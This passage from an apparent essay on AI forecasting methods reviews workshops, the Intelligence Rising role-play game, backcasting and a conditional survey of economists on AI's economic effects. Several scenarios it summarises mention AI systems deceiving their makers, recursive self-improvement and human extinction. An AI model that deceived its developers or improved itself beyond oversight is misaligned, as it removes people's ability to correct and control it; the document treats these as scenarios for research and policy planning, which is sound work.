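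On the second day the attendees split into five groups, which covered productivity, the spread of AI through the economy, income inequality, developing countries and the quality of life. Each group drew a causal diagram, a chart of boxes and arrows that shows what affects what. A diagram about productivity, for example, might link the length of a typical clinical trial in 2030, which anyone can measure, to how strictly governments regulate drug testing with AI, which is harder to measure, and then to productivity. The inequality group used the Palma ratio, which divides the income of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%, and tried out part of its diagram on transport, where self-driving cars could shift income from drivers to fleet owners.

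In the earlier example of the automated debt claim, a diagram like these with an arrow from commercial demand to the law would have prompted the organiser to ask the lawyer how lawmakers would respond if firms wanted the system. But each group drew its own diagram, so the groups could still miss a connection between, say, inequality and regulation if different groups covered them.

The attendees also answered ten forecasting questions on the Metaculus website, this time giving their real expectations, as the organisers wanted. They forecast that by 2030 there would be 6% more physicians and 9% fewer programmers, that workers' share of the world's income would be stable, and that median income would rise roughly in line with existing trends. For world unemployment they expected what Cheng and colleagues call a "moderate (2%) increase", which could mean two percentage points or 2% of the current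 rate. Metaculus' *What will the total world unemployment rate be in 2030?* (2024) later showed an estimate of 6.44% from 24 forecasters, some of whom may not have attended. That is about 1.5 percentage points above the 2024 rate of roughly 5%, so an increase of two percentage points seems the more likely meaning.

In a debate about workers' share of income, one side argued that AI would spread slowly and make workers more productive. The other replied that AI was already starting to replace people in call centres and transport. Opinions converged on little change in the share by 2030, partly because sceptics pointed out that it had stayed flat through earlier technologies, including the internet.

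### Do the stories contradict the forecasts?

The stories assumed that Scenario 3 had happened, while the forecasts had to allow for the chance that it would not, so a story with 40% unemployment can be consistent with a forecast of 6% or 7%. Suppose an attendee believes her story completely, and expects 40% world unemployment if Scenario 3 arrives by 2030 and 5% if it does not. If she gives Scenario 3 a 10% chance, her average forecast is 0.10 × 40 + 0.90 × 5, or 8.5%. Her median, the figure she thinks the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, is still 5%. It would stay there until she gave Scenario 3 a 50% chance, so a group's median can reflect almost none of its members' worries.

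The range around a median may be more informative. Metaculus' *Global labor share of GDP in 2030* (2024), on another of the conference's questions, had a median of 52% from 25 forecasters, with a quarter of the probability below 46.7%. A fall of five points in six years would be extraordinary for a figure that the sceptics described as flat, so the forecasters may have been allowing for something like Scenario 3. But they also put a quarter of the probability above 57.7%, which mass replacement of workers cannot explain. Some of the range probably comes from uncertainty about the statistic.

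Geography could also explain some of the difference. The forecast covered the whole world, and the attendees expected AI to spread unevenly. If unemployment reached 40% in rich countries, which have roughly a sixth of the world's workers, and stayed at 5% elsewhere, the world rate would be about 11%.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of putting AI to use will limit its spread through 2030, even if its abilities advance rapidly. If so, 40% unemployment in 2030 is unlikely even in Scenario 3, which still conflicts with the stories. The stories probably left out the time adoption takes, because the organisers had specified what AI could do and it is easy to imagine the effects of such a system as if they had already happened.

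The organizers could have tested this by asking attendees what unemployment would be in 2030 if Scenario 3 were true that year. An answer near 40% would mean that the attendees believed their stories, and an answer near 10% would suggest that they had been describing a later decade. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance and were much less certain about the economy in that case.

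An organiser can also avoid the problem by fixing the economic outcome instead of the technology. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* (2026) describes a workshop in Washington where more than 40 economists, technologists and policy specialists discussed a single scenario for 2030, in which economic growth had nearly doubled but underemployment had risen from 8% to 14% and reached people with degrees. The participants predicted more unrest and lower fertility, and thought retraining would not be enough. This design gets to policy quickly, but it makes little use of the economists' knowledge of how AI affects jobs, because the organisers have already decided what those effects are.

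### AI Pathways

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had tried to connect stories to probabilities in 2023. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, describes a two-day event with about 20 participants. The organisers wrote four versions of 2030:

- In "The Pause Perdures", society holds AI to about one generation beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.
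- In "Gatekeeper", an international organisation runs the only superintelligent system and supports an agreement that prevents rivals.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand more and more decisions to competing companies' systems until the human population is falling and few have noticed.
- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The specialists listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each of these futures. They and the organisers then took the top twenty or so and looked for relevant government policies or agreements between companies. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster estimated probabilities for the resulting questions. On average, five or six people answered each question, and Aldred warns against treating the medians as authoritative.

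| Event | Median forecast in 2023 |
|---|---|
| US limits on computing power for AI by 2027 | 15% |
| US–China treaty on openness about large training runs by 2030 | 16% |
| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% |
| Joint promise by three of the largest AI labs to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% |
| "Moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030 | 80% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 | 2% |

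The 80% is less alarming than it sounds next to the 2%, because the definition of a moderate catastrophe is broad. A disaster counts if it leads a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, with no minimum number of deaths. The participants thought such an event would matter politically. They put the chance of limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if one happened first and 10% if not.

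Aldred reports that participants were most optimistic about two policies. API restrictions would stop language models from calling themselves through the interface that other software uses, and model export controls would make it illegal for Americans to release powerful models openly. Participants worried that AI agents would improve their own software in a loop, and gave this a 90% chance without API restrictions and 67% with them. They gave it a 60% chance with both policies in force and 90% with only one or neither.

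Aldred does not point out that these forecasts are consistent with API restrictions having almost no effect on their own. The participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027 and both policies together a 5% chance, so if API restrictions arrive, export controls come with them about five times in seven. If API restrictions had almost no effect on their own, the chance of self-improvement given API restrictions would be 5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × 90%, or about 69%, which is close to the 67% the participants gave. This calculation combines medians that may come from different people, but a policymaker who pushed for API restrictions alone because of the 67% figure could be wasting the effort.

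The list of policies was arguably more valuable than the probabilities. The workshop participants considered export controls on AI models three years before the US Commerce Department used such controls against Anthropic's models, although they imagined a ban on open releases rather than a letter to one company.

Some of the probabilities can now be scored too. Companies have released freely downloadable models better than GPT-4, so the 45% forecast has a Brier score of about 0.30, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The question about a joint promise is harder to settle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. Whether that "constrains" development depends on where each company sets its threshold.

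### Playing the parts

Participants in a workshop say what they think others would do, while those in a role-play exercise have to act as other people act against them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Three of the researchers ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. The game grew out of a survey of methods in which Avin found too few realistic role-plays about AI.

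Eight to twelve people usually play, in four teams. Two teams represent the American and Chinese governments, and two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, and then each writes down up to two actions in its own words, such as bribing a rival's engineers, offering visas to AI researchers or blockading Taiwan. Each team also divides its research effort among branches of a chart of future technologies. A team may keep its choices secret, and all teams commit before learning what the others have chosen.

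The facilitator then decides what happens, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for money and for military, cyber and persuasive power. New AI products bring problems such as misinformation or job losses, which lower a score for global stability unless somebody deals with them. Every second turn, a dice roll weighted by events decides the US presidential election. The chart ends in "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

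The three facilitators reported that companies raced one another, and that in quite a few sessions the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. They said global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Few sessions produced a treaty to slow down, and when one did, at least one team usually cheated. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every session. Many of the players knew the arguments about AI risk well, and some worked on it professionally.

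Some of these results come from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments looked slow. Players may also have refused to delay partly because the game ends. A player on the last turn has nothing to gain by waiting, while a real company can release its product the next year. Anthropic did hold back an earlier version of Mythos from the public, though that model was far from the end of the game's chart.

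The attacks by the losing side are more informative, because the rules allowed them but did not require them. In the game, a military crisis often broke out because a company was close to deploying advanced AI. The two events look like separate matters on a questionnaire, where an engineer forecasts the deployment and a diplomat forecasts the crisis. An engineer who forecasts deployment from technical trends alone will miss the possibility that a rival government tries to prevent it.

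The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used role-play to help write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and a race with China follows. The group reports that about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text. It wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and threw out one complete draft and started again. The published story splits when a committee has to decide whether to keep using a system that appears to be deceiving its makers. If the committee keeps using it, humanity dies, and if it slows down, people survive. In 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, no team facing a similar choice slowed down.

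### Working backwards

Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works back to the steps that could lead there. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes two advantages. A fixed destination leaves fewer paths to consider than working forwards from today, where new branches appear every year. Asking how to bring about a future also directs people to what they can do, while asking what is most likely can make them passive.

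Their workshop, which RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024, had 12 participants, including business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. Half of them received a version of 2045 called "Rising Choir", in which robots do over 95% of daily tasks, software lets billions of people vote on everything from local matters to treaties, and the world economy is twenty times larger. The other half received "The Singularis", in which people with AI-enhanced abilities live in harmony with unenhanced people, and everyone works ten hours a week. Each group imagined that it had written a bestseller in 2045 about how its scenario came about, and a journalist interviewed its spokesperson about the book.

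Over lunch, staff of the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases: machines that displaced workers, electricity and the stock-market bubbles around new technologies, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then revised their stories.

In the morning, the Rising Choir group mostly criticized its scenario. For example, it doubted that AI would make the economy twenty times larger by 2045, which would require growth of about 15% a year when 3% is normal. The Singularis group found a path to its scenario. Patients with chronic diseases would demand AI implants as treatment, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually go beyond restoring health. A computer scientist who started from today's technology might well have missed the role of the drug and device regulator. After the history, the Rising Choir group discussed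 whether twentieth-century institutions could cope with such a world, and the Singularis group discussed how governments could regulate without stopping innovation.

Lempert and colleagues think the history expanded the participants' imagination and made the discussion more realistic. They may be right, but the participants had also spent the morning on the scenarios and had probably run out of objections to them by the afternoon. Giving the history to only one group would have separated the two effects, and Lempert and colleagues recommend designing later workshops to measure what history adds.

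The Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a related exercise held in July 2026. The Partnership, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, invited 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, campaign groups and international bodies to consider a slow and a fast version of 2030, based partly on OECD scenarios. Participants then worked back from these futures to what governments and employers should start doing in 2026. Neither future had been chosen as desirable, so they looked for measures that would work in both.

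This approach can make a forecast unnecessary. If expanding apprenticeships is worth doing in both futures, a government can do it without knowing which future is more likely. Participants who discussed the United States generally put training first in both. Those who discussed the rest of the world tended to see training as most useful in the slow future, and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the fast one. A government that agrees with the second group needs to know how likely the fast future is before it can divide its budget. Scenario work can therefore show which probabilities are worth asking a panel to estimate.

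### Vivid stories, dominant voices and missing scores

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, which can't be right, because the suspension happens in every case where both events happen.

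AI scenarios carry the same danger, and frightening ones probably carry more of it. In the public consultation on the UK's 2023 scenarios, participants found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. The Government Office for Science had also left out any largely benign future so that policymakers would have problems to solve. Someone who reads five troubled futures could easily conclude that trouble is certain. For its 2026 edition, the office added the scenario "Augmented Growth", partly to give a more balanced picture.

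The best remedy is to ask for probabilities separately. Participants at AI Pathways worked with one story in which humanity dies out by 2030 and another in which the population is collapsing, yet their median probability that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 2%. The Threshold 2030 forecasts also stayed close to trend. Neither event had a comparison group that read no scenarios, so the stories may have raised the estimates somewhat, but they clearly did not overwhelm the forecasters' judgement.

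Workshop participants also lack the anonymity of a Delphi study. Avin warns of groupthink and conservatism when experts work together, and notes that a role-play depends heavily on the facilitator's skill. Most participants in the RAND workshop had some connection to its organisers, and most people would find it hard to contradict a former member of Congress in a group of six. When the Threshold 2030 debaters converged on a stable share of income for workers, they may have been persuaded or may have deferred to the economists.

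Organisers have ways to limit this. At Threshold 2030, people wrote their stories alone before they debated. Partnership on AI had participants vote on proposals and agree not to attribute remarks to individuals. In Intelligence Rising, teams can keep their moves secret. The facilitators' influence is harder to remove. The same three people designed Intelligence Rising, ran the sessions, ruled on the players' actions and wrote up the results, and they had completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They acknowledge this bias. Running the game with independent facilitators would show which patterns still appear.

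The most serious objection to scenarios is that nobody can score them for accuracy. The Government Office for Science replies that scenarios are for situations where people do not know even the range of possible outcomes, and that calculating probabilities cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) adds that a concrete shared future gives people something better to discuss than abstract probabilities. Both points are reasonable, but scenario writers still cannot learn whether they are good at it, because events cannot prove them wrong.

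One can still check whether events stay within the range that a set of scenarios covers. The UK's 2023 set included "AI Disappoints", in which AI improves only somewhat by 2030. In the slowest future of the 2026 set, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, so the bottom of the earlier range had become too low within three years. Workshops can also produce questions for forecasters to answer and organisers to score. Threshold 2030 attendees wrote more than eighty, and counted world unemployment and the share of workers whom AI will replace entirely among the most important.

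Role-play can even produce forecasts directly. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting how six real conflicts had ended. People using their own judgement were right 28% of the time, game theorists 37%, and groups who acted out the conflict 64%. The conflicts had a few parties and a handful of possible outcomes, so the result may not carry over to a ten-year race between superpowers. It might carry over to something like the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026. On the day of the directive, players could have taken the parts of the Commerce Department, Anthropic, its customers and its rivals, and recorded whether and when the government gave way in the exercise. They could have checked that forecast against the real outcome in less than three weeks.

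## The conditional forecast: separating AI progress from its effects

The organisers of Threshold 2030 collected stories about assumed futures and forecasts about the real one, but nothing that connected the two. A conditional forecast can connect them by estimating what would happen if a stated assumption were true. For example, an economist who doubts that AI will advance rapidly by 2030 can still forecast that growth would average 3.3% a year if it did. This separates her estimate of AI's effects from her doubts about its progress.

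Conditional questions also let an organiser divide the work between fields. Computer scientists can estimate how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress are, and economists can estimate the growth that would go with each. The organiser weights each growth figure by the probability of its scenario and adds them up:

overall growth = P(slow) × growth if slow + P(moderate) × growth if moderate + P(rapid) × growth if rapid

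A conditional forecast does not identify causes. Suppose rapid AI progress is more likely in a booming economy because investors have more money for data centres. A forecaster who learns that progress was rapid should raise her estimate of economic growth, even if she thinks AI added nothing to it.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the source of the 14% chance of rapid progress in the last section, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups conditional questions about the US economy. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela of the institute led the study, and Open Philanthropy, which also funds LEAP, paid for it.

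### Who answered

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) completed the survey. It removed 26 who did not meet its criteria, leaving 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. The institute calls the last two groups "AI experts". Thirty-eight of the 54 superforecasters invited also took part, as did 401 members of the public.

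Only 24 of the economists came from a list of people who work on AI. Another 43 study economic growth or technological change in general, which partly addresses the earlier worry that LEAP's economists agree with its computer scientists because they read the same papers. The institute also invited famous economists from a list that included every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, and two people from that list joined the sample.

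The survey took eight hours on average. The institute paid experts $100 an hour and superforecasters $60 an hour, for five to ten hours, and paid members of the public $30 or $40 in total. It offered prizes for the best written reasons but, unlike LEAP, did not reward accuracy.

The economists who answered were younger and more European than those invited, so the institute reweighted their answers by region and years of experience. Only 35% of them worked in North America, compared with about 55% of those invited, although all the questions concerned the United States. If region were the only adjustment, each North American answer would count as about 1.6 answers. The weighting made the growth forecasts slightly lower and the employment forecasts somewhat gloomier. It also means that about 24 North Americans represent more than half of the invited economists.

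### Three speeds of progress

Like LEAP, the survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capability by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of five days or less | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Literature reviews like a capable PhD student's | Rapid improvements in areas such as solar cells | Years of research in months or days |
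| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Robots | Load dishwashers slowly in some modern homes | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

A capability counted only if AI could do the task as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay. The institute told participants that the scenarios described capability and that laws, social norms or slow integration could delay adoption.

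Participants gave the probability that each scenario would get the most votes from a panel of experts in 2030. This wording avoids the confusion between vote shares and probabilities in LEAP's first report. But the question also showed participants the average vote shares that LEAP's experts had predicted (30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid), and some may have stayed close to those figures.

They then forecast growth and other outcomes four times, once overall and once for each scenario. For the main outcomes, they gave a middle estimate. For the overall and rapid cases, they also gave a low estimate, with a 10% chance that the true figure would be lower, and a high estimate, with a 10% chance that it would be higher.

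The institute checked whether each person's answers were consistent. Someone who expects growth of 2% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one cannot consistently expect 4% overall, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The institute invited people who failed a check to revise their answers, and removed some of the forecasts they did not fix. This changed the group results little. Weighting the economists' median growth forecast for each scenario by the average probability they gave that scenario gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, which is also their median overall forecast.

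### What each group expected

The growth figures below are medians, for average annual growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The probabilities are averages.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if rapid | Growth around 2050 | Growth around 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
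| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 2.5% is close to the recent average of 2.4% but higher than most other forecasts. Of the nine official and private forecasts that the institute compared for 2025–2029, eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two long-run forecasts are 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists seem to have already included a modest benefit from AI.

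They gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress but expected little extra growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, their reasons included the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some economists doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10% because none ever has. The participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect a wave of scientific discoveries, and a few pointed out that US output might stop being a useful measure if much of the economy moved into space.

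The groups differ most about growth around 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Two decades of growth at the AI experts' 5.3% would leave the economy about 40% larger than two decades at the economists' 3.5%. The AI experts also disagree with one another far more. The middle half of their answers runs from 3.1% to 10%, compared with 3% to 4.5% for the economists.

In the rapid scenario, the AI experts expected faster growth than the economists but a lower income for the typical household. Their median forecast for that income in 2050 was $95,000 after inflation, compared with the economists' $100,000. The AI experts expected workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% to 40%, while the economists expected it to fall to 45%. Both groups expected the richest tenth of households to own about 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

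The economists expected the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and to 59.2% if it is slow. The institute attributes the 4.2-point difference to AI and converts it to roughly 10 million lost jobs, based on about 270 million adults. It warns that the two scenarios probably differ in other ways too, so the figure doesn't isolate AI's effect.

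LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and March 2026, which allows a comparison with computer scientists. The median computer scientist gave rapid progress a 15% chance, and the median LEAP economist gave it 20%. But if progress were rapid, the computer scientists expected economic growth of 5% a year to 2030, while the economists expected only 3%. The groups are small and their answers overlap, but this gap is much wider than the one between their overall forecasts of 3% and 2.5%, so asking only for an overall forecast would have hidden most of the disagreement.

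From these figures, an organiser who takes the probabilities from the computer scientists and the growth rates from the economists gets an overall forecast of about 2.7%. Taking both from the computer scientists gives about 3.5%. Combining medians this way is rough, but nearly all of the difference comes from whose growth rates she uses.

### Cunningham's argument

Many economists would have predicted that forecasters disagree mainly about AI progress, not its economic effects. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. He concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", a claim the Forecasting Research Institute quotes and disputes. He thought three economic questions mattered less: how much AI is already contributing,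 how fast it will spread, and how well its services can replace human ones.

The lowest estimate, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, shows why he thought so. Acemoglu assumes that AI can help with 20% of American work tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that they will save 27% of the labour cost of each automated task. AI then affects 4.6% of all tasks and raises total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.71% over the decade. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, objects that this kind of calculation effectively assumes AI will not improve. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that machines can do every task within 20 years, and get growth of about 18% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts the same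 two projections, and its first question is also which jobs AI can automate.

Changing only the assumptions about AI in Acemoglu's calculation tests this argument. Suppose AI improves until it can help with 60% of tasks, and firms automate 80% of those, saving 90% of the labour cost on each. Scaling his estimate in proportion raises the gain over ten years from 0.71% to about 25%, or a little over 2% a year. Proportional scaling is unreliable for changes this large, but better AI has multiplied the estimate by about 35, which supports Cunningham. Growth of 2% a year is still far below 18%, and the rest of the gap comes from economic questions, such as whether abundant machines can substitute for scarce workers throughout the economy.

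Cunningham also noted that forecasters on Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI capabilities but almost flat economic trends, which was awkward for his view. He suggested that each forecaster might expect dramatic effects, but that uncertainty or disagreement about when the capabilities would arrive could smooth the combined forecast. Unlike an overall forecast, the institute's conditional forecasts can test this explanation, at least for its own participants. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% around 2050.

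### Where two forecasters part

Two invented forecasters show how conditional answers can locate a disagreement.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 40% |
| Growth if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 10% |
| Growth otherwise | 2.4% | 3% |
| Overall growth | 2.55% | 5.8% |

A's overall forecast rises to 2.84% if she adopts B's probability and keeps her own growth figures, and to 3.98% if she keeps her probability and adopts B's growth figures. A could therefore be persuaded that AI will advance quickly and barely change her forecast, because she thinks rapid progress adds only 1.1 points to growth.

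If B adopts A's probability of rapid progress, his forecast drops from 5.8% to 3.98%, because he thinks rapid progress adds seven points to growth. If he adopts A's growth figures instead, it drops to 2.84%. Both should conclude that they disagree mostly about effects. But the pace of AI matters six times as much to B as to A, so the share of the disagreement that is about AI progress depends on whose growth figures one uses to measure it.

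### Splitting the variance

The institute made this comparison for a whole group at once. It used variance, which measures how spread out a set of numbers is. Imagine picking an economist at random, then picking a scenario using her probabilities, then picking a growth rate from the range she gave for that scenario. Call the growth rate *Y*, the economist *I* and the scenario *R*, which is 1 for rapid progress and 0 for slow or moderate progress. The paper's appendix shows that the variance of *Y* is the sum of four parts:

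Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + Var(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*])

E means "the average of" and the vertical bar means "given". The table describes the parts in the same order and gives each one's share of the variance in the economists' forecasts.

| Source of variance | Growth to 2030 | Growth around 2050 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
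| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance in forecast growth to 2030, and disagreement about the pace of AI accounts for 0.3%. The institute found the same pattern for wealth, unemployment and household income, and in the other groups. Contrary to Cunningham, it concludes that experts differ mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Most of the variance, though, arises because the typical economist is very unsure what will happen even when told how fast AI progresses.

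The last part of the formula is easier to interpret in a simpler form. If *p* is each economist's probability of rapid progress, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the group's average growth forecasts with and without it, the last part equals

Var(*p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀)²

For growth to 2030, the published percentages imply that *m*₁ − *m*₀ is only about one point. If the economists had agreed with B that rapid progress adds seven points, the same spread of probabilities would have produced 49 times as much variance. The economists disagree about the pace of AI: a quarter of them gave rapid progress 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This hardly affects the growth forecasts because, on average, they expect rapid progress to change growth so little. The institute's result and Cunningham's can therefore both be right. His published models mostly assume very different levels of AI, while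 the surveyed economists considered the same three levels and still expected modest effects from the highest.

### What the split can miss

The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, and the economists disagreed much more about how likely those were than about the rapid one. The middle half of their probabilities for slow progress runs from 17% to 60%. The calculation counts any resulting difference in growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. This error is probably small for growth to 2030, because the economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. A rough estimate from the spread of their probabilities puts the variance wrongly attributed to effects at 1% to 2% of the total, which is several times the 0.3% for disagreement about pace but much less than the 16.1%.

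Timing is a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, so the most capable systems might arrive after most of the growth they are supposed to affect. For the 2050 forecasts, the scenarios stop too early, because what AI can do in 2030 tells us little about what it can do two decades later. Suppose two economists both assume moderate progress by 2030, but one expects AI to surpass people at everything by 2040 and the other expects it to stall. Their growth forecasts for 2050 will differ because they disagree about AI, but under the formula this counts as disagreement about economics.

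The AI experts' answers suggest that this happened. Assuming moderate progress by 2030, they expected growth of 4% around 2050, while the economists expected 2.8%. The AI experts also disagreed with one another over labour force participation in 2050 about as much in the slow and moderate scenarios as in the rapid one. The survey could have separated the two kinds of disagreement by describing AI in 2040 as well.

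Each scenario also bundles several capabilities that may not advance together. AI agents already often finish day-long software tasks, roughly meeting the slow scenario's standard for software four years early, but this does not imply similar progress on the household robots in the same scenario. Two economists who assume "rapid progress" may therefore picture different worlds if only one of them includes the robots, and the formula again counts the difference as disagreement about effects. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this but thinks it mattered little, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

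The institute also capped growth at 10% in the pooled analysis so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. This barely affects the economists, but a quarter of the AI experts gave a middle estimate of 10% or more for growth around 2050 in the rapid scenario. If B had said 30% instead of 10%, his overall forecast would be 13.8%, and the cap would hide most of that. The cap reduces the measured disagreement about effects, but it also narrows the gap between scenarios, which determines how much disagreement about pace matters, so it is hard to say which side of the argument the cap favours.

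The analysis excluded some answers because they were inconsistent. A person who gives rapid progress a high chance and expects it to transform growth should also give a wide range for overall growth. If that range is narrow, the formula implies a negative variance for the other scenarios, which is impossible. According to the main text, this removed 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, but a table in the appendix lists 6% to 16%. The rule is most likely to remove people who think rapid progress is both likely and important, whose forecasts depend most on the pace of AI.

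### Reasoning inside an unlikely world

Conditional forecasts assume that people can imagine a scenario they consider improbable and work out what would follow. Even specialists find this hard. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did ask, he concluded that this might happen and that the results would be "bananas".

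The economists' answers about jobs suggest that some of them had the same difficulty. Each participant ranked ten groups of occupations by expected employment growth to 2030, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant or related to a published measure of how exposed each occupation is to language models. In the rapid scenario, AI does the work of paralegals, bookkeepers and customer service staff better than any human, but the median economist still expected office and professional jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, the same as today. The AI experts expected 18% and the superforecasters 16%.

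The economists could defend these answers. The scenario concerns capability, each occupation had only a handful of ratings, and an office worker may keep the job even if software does most of the task. Assuming slow adoption is also reasonable for 2030, but it seems less so for 2050, when firms would have had two decades to use systems that the scenario defines as cheap and reliable.

Another possible cause, according to the institute, is that the survey displayed the historical data prominently next to each question. It takes effort to write down 15% while looking at forty years of growth between 1% and 5%. The institute could test this by showing the graph to only half the participants. It could also ask people to spend an hour describing the rapid scenario before forecasting it, as the Threshold 2030 attendees did, and see whether their forecasts change.

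Only the forecasts for the scenario that comes closest to what has happened by 2030 can be scored. The economists' forecasts for rapid progress differ most from the AI experts' and are the most useful for planning, but by the economists' own estimate there is an 86% chance that those forecasts can never be scored.

### Similar forecasts, different policies

The survey also asked whether the United States should adopt six policies. This table gives the share of each group in favour.

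| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants for displaced workers | 72% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| Large federal spending on AI research and infrastructure | 56% | 35% | 21% | 45% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 35% | 39% | 48% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 31% | 42% | 45% | 55% |
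| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

The public was four times as likely as the economists to support a job guarantee, although the two groups had similar expectations for growth and employment. The economists expected a guarantee to raise labour force participation by one percentage point by 2030, and by two points if AI progress is rapid, more than any other policy. They expected a basic income to lower participation by two points, yet more than twice as many of them supported a basic income as supported a job guarantee. Better forecasts would not resolve this disagreement, which is about cost, fairness and the role of government.

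Participants' support for a policy may still depend partly on the scenario. The institute asked them to predict each policy's effects both overall and after rapid progress, but asked only once whether they supported the policy, without naming a scenario. Several participants wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. An economist who opposes one today might support it if labor force participation fell to 55%, but her survey answer would be the same as that of an economist who would oppose it in any scenario.

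## The joint model: one calculation built from several fields

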